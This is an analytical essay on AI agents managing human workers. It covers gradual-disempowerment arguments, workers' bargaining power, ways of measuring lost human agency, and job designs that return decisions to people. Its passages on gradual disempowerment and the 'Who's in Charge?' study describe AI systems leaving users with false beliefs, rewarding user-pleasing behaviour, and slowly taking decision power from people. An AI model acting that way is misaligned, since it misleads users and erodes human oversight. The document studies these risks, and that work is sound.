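The same sensors could make autonomous groups work better. Adler and Cole objected to Uddevalla's long cycles because nobody could track what happened within them. A modern system could record each step of a two-hour job, detect that one team had found a quicker way to fit a dashboard, and show the others. A plant could then keep whole-car assembly and still learn as NUMMI did. The teams would have to receive the data and decide for themselves what to change, which would make them self-managing in Mumford's sense. If the data went only to an AI that assigned the work, the AI could use them to divide the job more finely.

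### Self-government without a productivity gain

If an AI knew more than any crew about the crew's own work, and crews produced more by obeying the AI, the argument from performance would support obedience. The case for autonomous groups would then have to rest on people's right to some control over the work that fills much of their lives.

The political scientist Robert Dahl made a strong version of this argument in 1985. He held that if democracy is justified in governing a state, it is also justified in governing a business, because both make binding decisions for the people in them. Few people would abolish a city's elections because a computer could plan the bus routes better. Most adults would resent always being told what to do outside work, however wise the instructions.

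One objection is that an employee has agreed to take orders and can leave, while a citizen is usually born under a government. But for many people, leaving a job means losing their income, and their next employer may use the same software to manage them. Another objection is that many workers do not want the responsibility. The Andon Market employee who called his job the easiest he had ever had was not asking for a say in how it was run. Such reluctance is a good reason to make participation optional, but a weaker reason to deny it to workers who want it.

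The job satisfaction of NUMMI's workers counts heavily in its favour if having a say is valuable only because people enjoy it. But if people are entitled to a say, workers can be content with their jobs and still lack something they are owed.

The argument also requires more self-government than an autonomous work group provides. Uddevalla's teams could choose their colleagues but not their targets, and at the company Barker studied, the teams governed themselves but each member lost some freedom to the others. Fuller self-government would give workers a say over targets and over what the AI records, and give each member some protection against the group.

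If a crew insists on arranging its own work when an AI could arrange it better, output falls and somebody has to bear the loss. On the composite coal face and in Ahmedabad, the workers' earnings depended partly on what they produced, so they shared in the gains from running their own work and would have shared in any losses.

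## The gradual disempowerment argument, tested on work

Volvo designed the Uddevalla plant to attract workers when they were scarce, and gave it up after unemployment rose. According to the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, something similar could happen to people in general, because institutions that no longer need them would have less reason to serve them.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, make this argument about the economy, culture and the state. It rests on five premises:

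1. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's work and consent.
2. Competition pushes businesses and governments to hand work and decisions to AI.
3. As institutions need people less, people lose influence over them.
4. Votes, laws and ownership do not make up for the loss, because they depend on the same need.
5. The loss is hard to reverse.

A government funded by income tax has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated, and a general who needs soldiers has a reason to consider which orders they would refuse. If AI generated the revenue and did the fighting, both reasons would weaken, even if every AI system did exactly what its users asked.

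*Gradual disempowerment*, a profile from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a process that could begin pleasantly, with the first leaders to adopt AI prospering and their rivals copying them. Later, a board that went against its AI's advice might see the share price fall, because the AI had the better strategy. People might only then notice that the systems were pursuing measures of success that no longer matched what was good for anyone. 80,000 Hours is very uncertain how likely any of this is.

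### Withholding work and shaping it

The argument mostly concerns AI that replaces people. In role inversion, however, the business still needs people's labour but no longer needs them to direct it. Workers have two sources of influence, which usually go together. They can withhold their work, and they can shape how it is done and what it produces.

| Worker | Can refusing hurt the business? | Any say in the plan? |
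|---|---|---|
| Coal miner in a hand-working pair | Yes | Yes |
| Assembly-line worker in a unionised plant | Yes, together with others | Some, through the union |
| Barista at the Stockholm café | Yes | Some, because Mona knows little about kitchens |
| Gig worker hired by an agent | Rarely | No |
| Worker whom a robot has replaced | No | No |

Workers who are replaced lose their say in the plan and their power to refuse at the same time. Under role inversion, they lose their say first and may keep the power to refuse, which they could in principle use to win back a say.

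But when workers lose their say over the work, their power to refuse it can also weaken. A miner in the old pairs knew which jobs the pit could not do without. Beth, the courier in the middle of the envelope's journey, cannot tell whether refusing would delay a party invitation or stop a rent increase, so she does not know how much leverage she has.

### Why institutions serve people

*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* challenges the argument's assumption that institutions serve people well enough today for corrections to work. If they don't, the rest of the argument needs re-examining. Taylor's pig-iron carriers might have said they had little influence left to lose. But the argument needs only a modest version of the assumption. 80,000 Hours concedes that institutions produce wars and pollution, but points out that people have on the whole become richer and longer-lived.

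States also support many people whose work they do not need. A reader commenting on Kulveit's post *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* asked why modern economies do this if systems support only people who contribute. Another answered that contributors care about their relatives. A government that stopped paying pensions would face opposition from the pensioners' working children as well as the pensioners. This is a good answer, but it means pensioners are safe partly because other people's work is still needed.

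Countries that depend on oil revenue offer the closest thing to a test of the argument. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a future AI economy to states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which earn most of their income from oil and so have little incentive to look after their citizens. It claims that most of those citizens live in abject poverty, but this is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent heavily on their citizens while giving them little political say. The comparison therefore better supports the fear that people will lose influence than the fear that they will become poor.

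Norway is a counterexample. It was a democracy before it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one. Institutions that people built while their work was needed may survive after it no longer is. But Norway still depends on its workers for much of its economy, and no country has yet managed without workers.

### Competition and the choice of manager

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives a stark version of the second premise. Businesses replace human managers with AI because refusing would put them at an immediate disadvantage. The AI then sets a pace that only more AI can match, and people lose the skills they would need to take charge again.

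Competition could also hurt businesses that use AI badly. Andon Market has lost money for most of its existence, and a company that let an agent split every job into one-minute tasks might repeat the mistakes made at the conventional coal face. If broad jobs produce more, companies that offer them should win customers.

This gives workers some protection, but it is unreliable. It lasts only until agents coordinate well enough to make narrow jobs profitable, and good results did not save the teams at Uddevalla. Competition also works slowly where customers cannot easily compare options, and strongly where speed is decisive. A trading firm may have to use AI to make decisions, while a barber does not.

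Some handovers can happen without competitive pressure. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an owner may voluntarily give up real authority because the adviser is well informed.

Evidence is mixed on how far decisions have moved from people to AI. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that collaborative use of its Claude models, in which the AI complements the user's abilities, had increased slightly since November 2025. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) scored the AI's freedom to make decisions on a scale of 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, an agent tool, than in its chat and office products, and about two-thirds of the gap came from people delegating more of the same task. The median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of discussion, while the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post had one human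 prompt.

That is a comparison between products, so it does not show a trend, but it suggests that people delegate more as they move from chatbots to agents. They still choose the goal and decide whether to use the result. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) reports that an MIT study of more than 20 companies found employees moving into supervisory roles. Most people who work with AI seem to hand it tasks, and role inversion remains rare.

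### The bargaining power of human components

If an AI can plan everything cheaply and lacks only someone to do the physical work, that person's labor could become expensive. In 1890 the economist Alfred Marshall used plasterers to explain how a small group of workers can push up its pay. Builders could not finish a house without plasterers, had no good substitute for them, and spent only a small part of the total cost on plastering. People who do the physical work in an AI's plan could be in the same position.

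Suppose a customer pays $100 for a delivery and the courier would do it for as little as $10. That is the floor on the courier's pay. The ceiling is what remains after the business has paid its other costs, or the price of a machine that could do the courier's part, if that is lower. Pay falls somewhere between the two:

pay = floor + b × (ceiling − floor),

where b measures the courier's bargaining power from 0 to 1.

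| Situation | Ceiling | Pay if b = 0 | Pay if b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People manage, and other costs are $60 | $40 | $10 | $25 |
| AI manages, and other costs are $5 | $95 | $10 | $52.50 |
| AI manages, and a robot could do the errand for $30 | $30 | $10 | $20 |

AI management more than doubles the pay of a courier with some bargaining power but doesn't change the pay of a courier with none. The ceiling on pay would rise less if rival businesses passed the savings on to customers. Once the business can hire a robot, pay falls below its original level, even if the robot never makes a delivery.

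In 2003, the sociologist Beverly Silver distinguished two sources of this power. Workers have marketplace bargaining power if their skills are scarce or jobs are plentiful. They have workplace bargaining power if stopping their work would stop much other work. A licensed electrician has plenty of marketplace power, while RentAHuman's errand workers have almost none, with about 50 people registered for every opening.

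Workers in narrow jobs can still have workplace bargaining power. At the end of 1936, workers occupied several General Motors plants in Flint, Michigan, including one that made bodies for many of the company's cars. Most of the workers did simple jobs that others could have learned quickly, but the company could not easily make the bodies elsewhere. After 44 days, General Motors recognised the United Auto Workers, whose membership grew from about 30,000 to 500,000 within a year.

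Industrial work became divided and routine over the same period in which workers gained influence. British trade unions grew from about 1.6 million members in 1892 to more than 8 million in 1920, and Parliament extended the vote in 1867, 1884 and 1918. This counts against the idea that people who do fragmented work must lose their political influence. It does not prove that factory work won anyone the vote, since party rivalry, fear of unrest and a world war also played a part.

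Factory workers, however, saw one another every day, knew who was angry, and could block the gate. Amir, Beth and Carla carry the same envelope but never meet. The continuous replanning that makes an agent's workflow less rigid also makes a strike less effective. If Beth refuses to go to the café, the agent can offer the errand to someone else or choose another route within seconds, whereas General Motors had no other source for many of its car bodies.

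Scattered workers can sometimes organise anyway. Deliveroo's couriers in London stopped work over a new pay scheme in August 2016. They had got to know one another while waiting for orders where the company's app had sent them. An agent that hires one person for one errand doesn't give workers a place to meet like this.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment underrate resistance. These accounts include feedback that makes matters worse, such as job losses that weaken workers politically, but leave out feedback that could stop the process, such as workers fighting back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s, and American screenwriters struck in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička adds that AI now threatens skilled professionals, who may be better placed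 to organise than earlier workers were.

The screenwriters' union and scarce skills helped them more than their anger did. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. On this evidence, workers who share a workplace or have scarce skills could gain from AI management, at least in pay. Scattered workers with common skills probably could not, even though the business would fail if they all refused at once.

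### Ownership and concentrated power

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, makes the most detailed case against the fourth premise. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he accepts that people may stop earning wages but argues that some people would still own the companies and machines. If AI systems earned nothing, all income would go to those owners. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could take more than half of those wages in tax and give the money to people.

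Few people own much capital, so Davidson expects this to end in extreme concentration of power among humans. If AI is aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues the interests of the people it works for, he finds it hard to see how the leaders of a few states and AI companies would lose control too. They would have truthful advisers to warn them and would be few enough to reach an agreement. He guesses that everyone being disempowered despite aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

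The AI-run shops fit this view so far. Their employees have lost influence over their work, but Andon Labs has gained a manager it can reprogram.

In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit describes a pattern in such answers. An economist expects the state to redistribute the income, a political scientist expects culture to restrain the state, and someone else expects economic power to shape culture. Each answer is reasonable alone, but it relies on another system to keep people in charge, and the economy, the state and culture would all need people less at the same time. Owning shares has the same weakness, because they are worth something only while courts and police enforce the owner's claim. People who live on dividends instead of wages therefore depend more on the state.

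Owners can also keep their property but lose their importance. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that the English aristocracy had land and political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Kings, who once had absolute power, became figureheads, which shows that a title can survive long after the authority behind it has gone. But the kings support the theory less well than they seem to, because English kings did not lose power quietly. Parliament's side executed one in 1649, and another fled the country in 1688.

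Davidson also made the best case he could for the opposing view, using a scenario in which about 20 companies sell AI that is slightly misaligned but does not seek power. The AI gives its users an advantage, and they adopt beliefs that justify relying on it. People who prefer truthful AI deploy less AI and fall behind, so users gain relative to other people while humanity's total share of control shrinks. Davidson found this case more convincing than he had expected.

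Role inversion seems more likely to concentrate power among owners than to end human control, because someone still sets the purpose, collects the profit and can switch the agent off. But the second outcome could follow the first. An owner of 50 shops who knows them only through an agent's reports might find it hard to change anything, and could then lose real authority much as the workers did.

A courier may hardly notice whether the owner is powerful or powerless, but the difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants to change the courier's conditions. A powerful owner can change them in response to a strike, a court ruling or an election. Winning over an owner who no longer understands the system achieves much less.

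Qureshi, summarising an interview with the researcher Rose Hadshar, describes three developments that could reinforce one another: people lose economic power and become less able to resist, confusion about facts keeps them from noticing, and both make it easier for a small group to seize control. The main objection, which Hadshar acknowledges, is that almost everyone would lose from such a concentration of power, including some of today's elites, and would have good reason to resist if they saw it coming.

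### Taking influence back

A slow process gives people time to react. Davidson argues that the problems of gradual disempowerment will be easier to understand once they start to appear, and that people could use AI to help solve them. He contrasts this with a sudden AI takeover, which might be too far advanced to stop by the time anybody noticed.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes dependence from permanent disempowerment, which requires people to lose both meaningful influence and every realistic means of restoring it. For example, a city depends on its water company, but it can replace the company's management.

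To return to human direction, a workplace needs somebody who knows how the whole job fits together. Component work makes such people scarcer, because a worker who carries one leg of a delivery doesn't learn to organise all three. One shop could hire an experienced manager from elsewhere. But if most shops had used AI managers for 20 years, there might be none to hire, and each owner would have reasonably left it to others to train them.

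Countries may reach that point at different times. Jedlička expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds because their institutions differ. Places that adopted it later could provide a warning and some people who have the missing skills. They could also come under pressure to catch up.

Jedlička criticises Kulveit and colleagues for mentioning a possible revolution but then assuming that a state with AI-assisted security forces would prevent it. The assumption has some basis, because past governments have fallen when soldiers refused to shoot. But if workers lose their say long before the police and army stop needing people, a popular movement could still succeed in the years between, and role inversion at work would be an early warning.

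### Measuring disempowerment

Moon and Boudreaux (2026) write in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organisation RAND, that no widely accepted measure of this kind of loss exists. They propose one based on coalitions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a matter whatever everyone else wants, and a decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive. They would track how many people the minimal coalitions contain, who those people are, and how decisive coalitions are distributed.

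A crew of five coal miners setting its own rota shows how the count would work.

| How the crew gets its rota | Minimal decisive coalitions | Who is in them |
|---|---|---|
| The miners vote, and the majority wins | 10 | Any three miners |
| The miners vote, but an AI can veto the result | 10 | Any three miners and the AI |
| The AI decides | 1 | The AI |
| The mine's owner decides | 1 | The owner |

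Moon and Boudreaux identify an end state in which a single minimal coalition decides everything. That coalition could be an AI or an owner. The number and size of coalitions would be the same in either case, so distinguishing rule by AI from concentrated human power would require knowing who belongs to the coalition.

A count can also leave out what happens before the vote. If the AI picks two rotas and the miners choose between them, the majority still wins, but the AI has already excluded every other rota. Moon and Boudreaux call this agenda control and list it as one of three ways AI can reduce human agency. The others are removing people from decisions and giving AI systems decision-making power. Anyone measuring a workplace would have to count drawing up the options as a separate decision.

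The largest measurement so far, in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), concerns individuals. The researchers used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, from one week in December 2025, for those that could leave users with false beliefs, replace their moral judgements with the AI's, or lead them to hand over actions that ought to express their own values. Two of the researchers, Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, also worked on the original gradual disempowerment paper.

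Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Signs that harm had occurred were rarer. Users appeared to have adopted and acted on false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and to have taken actions they regretted in 0.018 per cent. Some had sent messages the AI wrote and later said "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following an AI's advice may never return to say so.

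About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development. Among conversations with user feedback, such risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kind of user giving feedback may have changed. Users also rated the risky conversations more positively than average, so training an AI to please users might make the problem worse.

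We can learn little from these figures about who holds power at work. Sharma and colleagues count a person as disempowered in a situation if the person's beliefs are inaccurate or their judgements and actions do not match their values. Vadim, who guessed correctly that a bot had hired him and was content to build its gym, would not count as disempowered. Neither would a courier who knows that the job is dull and badly paid but needs the money. Sharma and colleagues describe the scenario in Kulveit's paper as a more structural and permanent form of disempowerment than the one they measured.

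*The Agentic Economy* (2026) lists indicators that would fit workplaces better, including how often people review AI-assisted decisions, how often they override the AI, how many automated decisions are later reversed, and whether the people affected can appeal. It proposes them for future research, so there are no results yet.

Override rates would be hard to interpret. If managers reject one recommendation in a hundred, the AI may be excellent or the managers may have stopped reading the recommendations. An employer could tell which by slipping in a few bad ones and counting how many the managers catch.

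### A stage before robots

Component work may not last long enough to reshape politics if machines soon take over the tasks. Charles Babbage, the English designer of early computing machines, observed in 1832 that dividing work into simple operations makes it easier to build machines to do them. AI agents make automation easier still, because they write an exact specification of each task and collect photos or videos of people doing it, which are useful for training robots.

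The history of telephone operators suggests how such a stage might end. Operators connected calls by plugging cables into a board, a narrow and closely timed job. The Bell System, which ran most American telephone service, began replacing them with automatic switches in 1919 and finished in 1978, so this component work lasted nearly 60 years after its replacement came into use. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found that young women who entered the labour market after automation found other jobs, while operators who lost their jobs were more likely to end up in lower-paid work or out of work.

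Warehouse picking looks like a similar stage. Amazon announced its millionth warehouse robot in 2025, and its software already records the goods, shelves and routes in its warehouses. Errands are harder to automate because they vary so much. A robot that can carry a parcel may not be able to persuade a receptionist to sign for it, and few businesses would buy a machine for a task they need done once.

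Most routine component jobs therefore look temporary, though some could last for decades. Odd, one-off tasks could persist as a category of work even as machines take over particular ones, since agents that can plan with little effort may attempt more things that need a person for some part. How long this work lasts depends mainly on the price and versatility of robots, and AI progress in designing them could shorten that time considerably.

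Records from AI-run businesses could show whether component work is a stage before automation or a lasting arrangement. If it is a stage, the hours of human labour behind each $1,000 of sales should fall year after year, and new tasks should not replace the ones that disappear. If it is lasting, agents should keep posting new kinds of task, and pay for them should rise as the planning around them gets cheaper. Pay that stays close to the cost of hiring a robot would show that competition from machines was already determining what people earn.

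The most informative cases would be those in which workers refuse a task together. An agent could then raise the pay, change the job to suit them, find other people or buy a machine. Raising the pay would show that workers can still gain something by withholding their work, and changing the job would show that they can also influence what the work involves. RentAHuman and Andon Labs could record how often each response occurs, but neither has published such a count so far.

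## Work designs that return decisions to people

An agent might change a job to suit workers who refuse a task, but its owner can also design the job so that workers make some of the decisions from the start. Zhu and Cai warn that having someone approve everything the agent does, the crudest way to put people back in charge, can cancel the value of delegating. They would ask for human judgement only where it could change the decision, and use code for checks it can do faster and more reliably. Wheeler and colleagues similarly suggest letting users set approval checkpoints and choose how far the AI leads at each stage of a task. These proposals mainly help an agent's user. A courier or packer can't change the agent's settings, so any rights they get have to be built into the job.

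### Whole tasks for a group

Giving a group a whole task gives its members back the right to decide how to divide it and who does each part. The property company's agent could offer Amir, Beth and Carla the entire delivery for a single payment, instead of hiring them for one leg each, and give them the address, the deadline and one another's phone numbers. They would decide who goes where, and Beth could tell Carla when the café closes. The agent would need only one photo, of the envelope at the front desk.

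Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents should occasionally delegate to groups, or through a qualified human intermediary, because people who deal mostly with an AI may lose touch with one another. Their contract-first rule favours delegating small pieces of work, but it allows an agent to delegate a whole task if it can verify the whole result. For example, an agent could delegate the entire delivery of an envelope, since the delivery is as easy to check as one leg of the journey. It would probably keep dividing the job of running a shop, because judging whether a shop is well run takes months.

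Trials of autonomous groups in mines and factories give this design more evidence than most of the others have, although changes in pay and staffing account for part of the gains. Members need training in several jobs, and when the group shares one payment, an unreliable member costs the rest money. Strangers hired for an afternoon have little reason to accept that risk. The design therefore suits a standing crew better than an errand marketplace, unless the agent keeps hiring the same people.

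### Results in place of instructions

If an agent specifies only the result and the deadline, workers choose the method and pace. Workers sometimes also depart from a prescribed method without permission. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, studied packers in Alibaba's warehouses, where software prescribes the box for each order and the sequence in which to fill it. The packers departed from these instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages.

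Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons why packers deviate from the software's instructions. In an "information deviation", the packer has information that the software lacks and can find a better solution. In a "complexity deviation", the packer cannot follow the instruction exactly, or would rather not. For example, the software might correctly calculate that a teapot, an umbrella and six jars fit into a small box, but finding the arrangement might take ten minutes. In these cases, packers usually switched to a larger box, which used more cardboard and slowed the packing.

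The researchers trained a model to predict which packages would make packers switch to a larger box, and had the software prescribe a larger box for those packages from the start instead of trying to enforce the original instructions. The test ran for two weeks in 2018 and covered 757 workers and 782,360 packages, according to Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues' (2022) summary of the same study. Orders went at random to the old software or the new. Among the packages the model targeted, the rate of switching to a larger box fell from 29.5 to 23.8 per cent, and average packing time fell by 4.5 per cent. Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, reports that the change could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year, even if it spends more on boxes.

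Random assignment makes this good evidence that a company can gain by fitting software to people. It is weaker evidence for giving people more discretion, because the packers gained no new right to decide. The researchers inferred what suited the packers from their behaviour, which they could do only because packers were already free to choose a different box from the one prescribed. If the warehouse had forced them to use the prescribed box, the records would have shown slow packing but not what the packers would have preferred.

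Amazon seems to have drawn the opposite lesson from a similar problem. It is testing software that checks staffing about every three minutes and flags workers to move to busier areas, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026). IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese summary of Business Insider's reporting, describes warehouse managers who ignored the recommendations and asked engineers to turn off the automation. A planning document listed enforcement as the final goal for 2026. Amazon said that the story's premise was incorrect, that the test involved a few American warehouses, and that managers still made the final staffing decisions.

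The managers complained that the software reacted too strongly to brief lulls and pulled people away from urgent work. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* quotes one manager who asked whether it understood that a tall, heavy man was better at "chasing" than a small woman of 67. This comparison may reflect local knowledge, but it may also reflect prejudice about age and sex, and a manager who never has to give reasons can act on either.

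Amazon's documents also contain a reasonable argument for enforcing the plan. If managers keep changing it, nobody can tell how well it would have worked. But the company could learn this by enforcing the plan on a random sample of shifts, much as Alibaba randomly assigned orders, without permanently taking the decision away from managers.

Discretion can also cause problems. The same documents describe warehouses that overstaffed their areas and hid hours by altering time records. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment on automatic stock ordering, found that store managers put off orders the system recommended and rushed to order when it recommended nothing. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues blocked some of the price changes that staff proposed for 32,000 products in 12 countries, and results improved on average. They blocked only changes that an algorithm predicted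 would do badly, so the experiment does not show that staff should never change prices.

*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, which uses data from a large retailer, helps explain the mixed results. Managers improved forecasts by overriding the model when past data were scarce or conditions uncertain, but made forecasts worse when others pressured them or their incentives were wrong. An owner could therefore let people choose the method, ask for a brief reason when they depart from the recommendation, and compare the results later. The owner should also check what people gain by departing from it, because a manager whose bonus depends on one area's output has a reason to report that area as short of staff.

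### Sharing the purpose and the plan

Workers need to know what a job is for to use their decision rights, although knowing this doesn't give them any new ones. A courier who knows only one leg of a delivery, for example, can do little with permission to reorganise it. The agent already has the plan, so it could easily send each worker the purpose of the job, the full sequence of tasks, the people waiting for their part and, afterwards, the outcome.

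Tomašev and colleagues propose a permanent record of who delegated what to whom. A marketplace could let workers read that record before accepting a task, which could keep them from unknowingly helping with a fraud that someone has split into innocent-looking tasks. An agent could still lie about why it wants the task done, but the worker would have proof of what it had said.

Sharing the plan may expose other people's private information, but the couriers could learn that the envelope holds notices to tenants without learning anyone's name or rent. Sharing data about the workers needs more care. Information Systems Research (2026) advises managers to help employees use their own performance data, but warns that showing such data to the whole team can feel like surveillance and harm performance. The shared plan should therefore show which tasks are late without ranking the people doing them,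 since ranking may encourage the peer pressure that Barker saw in self-managing teams.

### Refusing, stopping and appealing

Letting workers refuse tasks gives them some control over what they are assigned, and letting them appeal against rejections gives them a say in what work is accepted. Workers can also share the right to stop work. At the NUMMI car plant, they could pull a cord to call for help with a fault, and the line stopped if nobody solved the problem in time. Toyota calls this signal an andon.

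Giving workers the right to stop a packing line can save money even if they often use it wrongly. Suppose stopping the line for five minutes costs $50 and letting a real fault continue costs $1,000. Stopping is worthwhile on average if the worker is right more than one time in 20.

On Wikipedia, people won a right to appeal against a machine. In 2010, the site's volunteers debated whether to approve ClueBot, a program that automatically removes vandalism. Leeds School of Business' *The rise of the bot boss* describes a 2026 study in which Jason Thatcher and four colleagues examined those debates. The bot caught about 70 per cent of the edits that people had identified as vandalism, but it also evaluated honest editors' work and sometimes overruled them.

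Editors could not change the bot themselves, so they took their objections to the committee that decided what bots were allowed to do, which raised them with the developers. The developers refined the bot's rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to challenge its decisions. Over time, its error rate fell.

The study covers only one bot, and the developers might have reduced its errors even if nobody had complained. The editors were also in an unusually strong position because they were unpaid volunteers whom the encyclopedia needed, they argued in public, and a committee that could say no already existed. An errand worker who objects to an agent's verdict has none of these advantages. The limits on ClueBot also did not permanently confine bots to minor roles. Qiu, Li and colleagues examined 200 Wikipedia articles in *Collaboration Patterns Between Humans and Bots in an Online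 Knowledge Community* and found that bots can start work and guide its flow much as people do.

Appeals usually concern one decision. Lee and colleagues argue that people directed by an AI need to be able to inspect and contest patterns in its decisions over time. The crew member who wondered why the same colleague always worked at the bar would have needed to see three months of rotas and to raise the pattern with somebody who could change the next one.

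For workers who never meet, Tomašev and colleagues would put protections into the contract, including compensation if the agent cancels and a right to renegotiate if circumstances change. Rogers could then have billed for the wasted taxi ride. A third party would hold the payment in escrow, and the work would count as satisfactory unless the agent challenged it within a set period and put up a bond. A panel of human experts or AI agents would settle the dispute. Accepting work by default is better for workers than RentAHuman's system, where the requester must approve the work before the payment is released.

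But the worker would also have to put up a stake before starting, and could face a penalty for withdrawing. A software agent can easily spare a stake, but someone who takes a $10 errand because they need the money may not have $5 to deposit. Fear of losing the deposit could also keep them on a job that turns out to be unsafe. The marketplace could provide the stake for human workers and waive the penalty when someone withdraws for safety, but the framework does not cover these details.

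Little of this exists yet in the standards that agents use. Tomašev and colleagues note that Agent2Agent treats a task as complete once it is marked complete, without further verification, and that AP2, a standard for authorising an agent's payments, has no escrow. They sketch an extension that would make an agent state the evidence it requires before anyone accepts the task. Before making a trip, a courier could then decline to share location data. Zhu and Cai give a longer list of what a market for human work needs, including workers' consent, screening for prohibited tasks, dispute resolution and rules about which country's law applies.

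### Keeping people in practice

People cannot judge a plan well if they never make one. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent should occasionally give people tasks it would otherwise assign elsewhere, purely to maintain their skills. Junior staff would get tasks slightly beyond their current ability, with templates that the agent gradually withdraws. A barista might complete Mona's draft of the weekly food order in March and write the whole order by June.

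If people take turns at planning, they share the right to decide how work is broken down and can challenge the agent's plan at other times. This may lower the payoff, because the agent may plan better. Aghion and Tirole's model, with the good adviser from the earlier example, gives a rough idea of how much planning practice is worthwhile for an owner. In that example, lack of practice lowers the owner's payoff by only 0.009 while the agent is working, but by 0.25 when it is not. If the owner stays in practice by planning some shifts alone, each of those shifts lowers the payoff by 0.328.

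| How often the agent is unavailable | Most practice that pays for itself |
|---|---|
| Never | About 1 shift in 36 |
| 1 shift in 20 | About 1 shift in 15 |
| 1 shift in 10 | About 1 shift in 9 |

As the agent becomes more reliable, a profit-seeking owner has less reason to pay for practice and would tend to drop it. If people need to plan one shift in ten to stay competent, practice is profitable only when the agent is unavailable at least 9 per cent of the time.

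### Someone who answers for the targets

An AI agent with a profit goal can set its own targets for speed, staffing and cost. Making a named person responsible for those targets returns the decision to a human, provided that person can change them. A person who can't is in what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for what a machine does despite having little control over it, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

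The named person needs time as well as power. Tomašev and colleagues discuss the span of control, the number of workers or agents one person can reliably oversee. They propose letting routine tasks through and requiring a written justification only when the system meets something uncertain or unexpected, so that the person doesn't approve requests out of habit.

They also propose "liability firebreaks" for long chains of delegation. At certain points, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask a person to renew its authority. Software has no money of its own, so the first option works only if a company or an insurer covers the agent's liability.

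*AESP* (2026) turns parts of the framework into a payment protocol that keeps a human as the final economic authority. This helps prevent runaway spending but doesn't give that person control over the work itself. Limiting an agent to $500 a day, for example, doesn't determine how fast anyone must pack. No trial has yet tested whether naming a responsible person improves conditions under an AI manager, so the case for this design rests mostly on reasoning.

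### A warehouse shift before and after

Suppose an AI agent runs the evening shift at a small warehouse, where 12 packers work eight hours a day, five days a week. It sends each packer one task at a time through a headset, moves people between benches every few minutes, times each box and docks pay for boxes it rejects. The owner asks for a design that gives the packers more control.

| Decision right | Before | After |
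|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The owner | The owner |
| Targets | The agent, based on the owner's profit goal | Dana, the site manager, after talks with the crew |
| Decomposition | The agent | The crew, starting from the agent's draft |
| Assignment | The agent | The crew |
| Method | The agent | Each packer, within safety rules |
| Pace | The agent | The crew, as long as the orders make the last truck |
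| Acceptance | The agent | The agent at first, with an appeal to Dana |
| Stopping | The agent and the owner | Any packer, for a fault or danger; the owner, for the whole site |

Under the new design, the agent forecasts the evening's orders, drafts a plan and warns the crew when a truck is likely to leave half empty. The crew meets for 15 minutes to change the plan and divide the jobs. On Tuesdays, two packers write a plan before they see the agent's version, and the crew compares the two. The agent no longer decides who does what, so role inversion has ended, although the warehouse still uses the agent all evening.

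The crew might simply accept the draft every night, which would leave the crew with formal authority over the plan and the agent with most of the real authority. The Tuesday exercise gives the packers some basis for disagreeing, and a shared bonus for getting orders out on time would give them a reason to.

The crew works 480 hours a week. Meetings take 15 of those hours, Tuesday planning 2 and training in one another's jobs 8, which leaves 455 for packing. To pack as many orders as before, the crew has to pack 5.5 per cent more an hour. The composite coal crew's advantage was several times larger, but an agent that already coordinates well may leave less waste to remove. If the gain were only 2 per cent, the warehouse would be about 16 hours short. At $25 an hour, that costs $400 a week, or $33 per packer, not counting Dana's time.

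### Surviving competition

A firm that pays the extra $400 has higher costs than a rival that does not, and central control may appear to save a great deal. Shopifreaks reports that Amazon's documents projected its staffing software could save nearly 7 million labour hours and $193 million a year, though Amazon says those figures are inaccurate and come from hypothetical models. Even if the figures were right, the projection presumably compared the software with Amazon's existing staffing, not with a crew that had the same information and assigned its own work, so it cannot show which of these two designs would be more competitive.

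The objection is stronger for some designs than others. The judgements in this table follow from the evidence and examples above, and real workplaces will vary.

| Design | Likely to pay for itself when | Likely to need outside support when |
|---|---|---|
| Whole tasks for a group | Handovers waste a lot of time | An AI coordinates small tasks well |
| Open method and pace | Conditions vary and workers know things the system does not | Work is uniform and the system has good data |
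| Shared purpose and plan | Workers can act on what they learn | The owner gains from keeping them uninformed |
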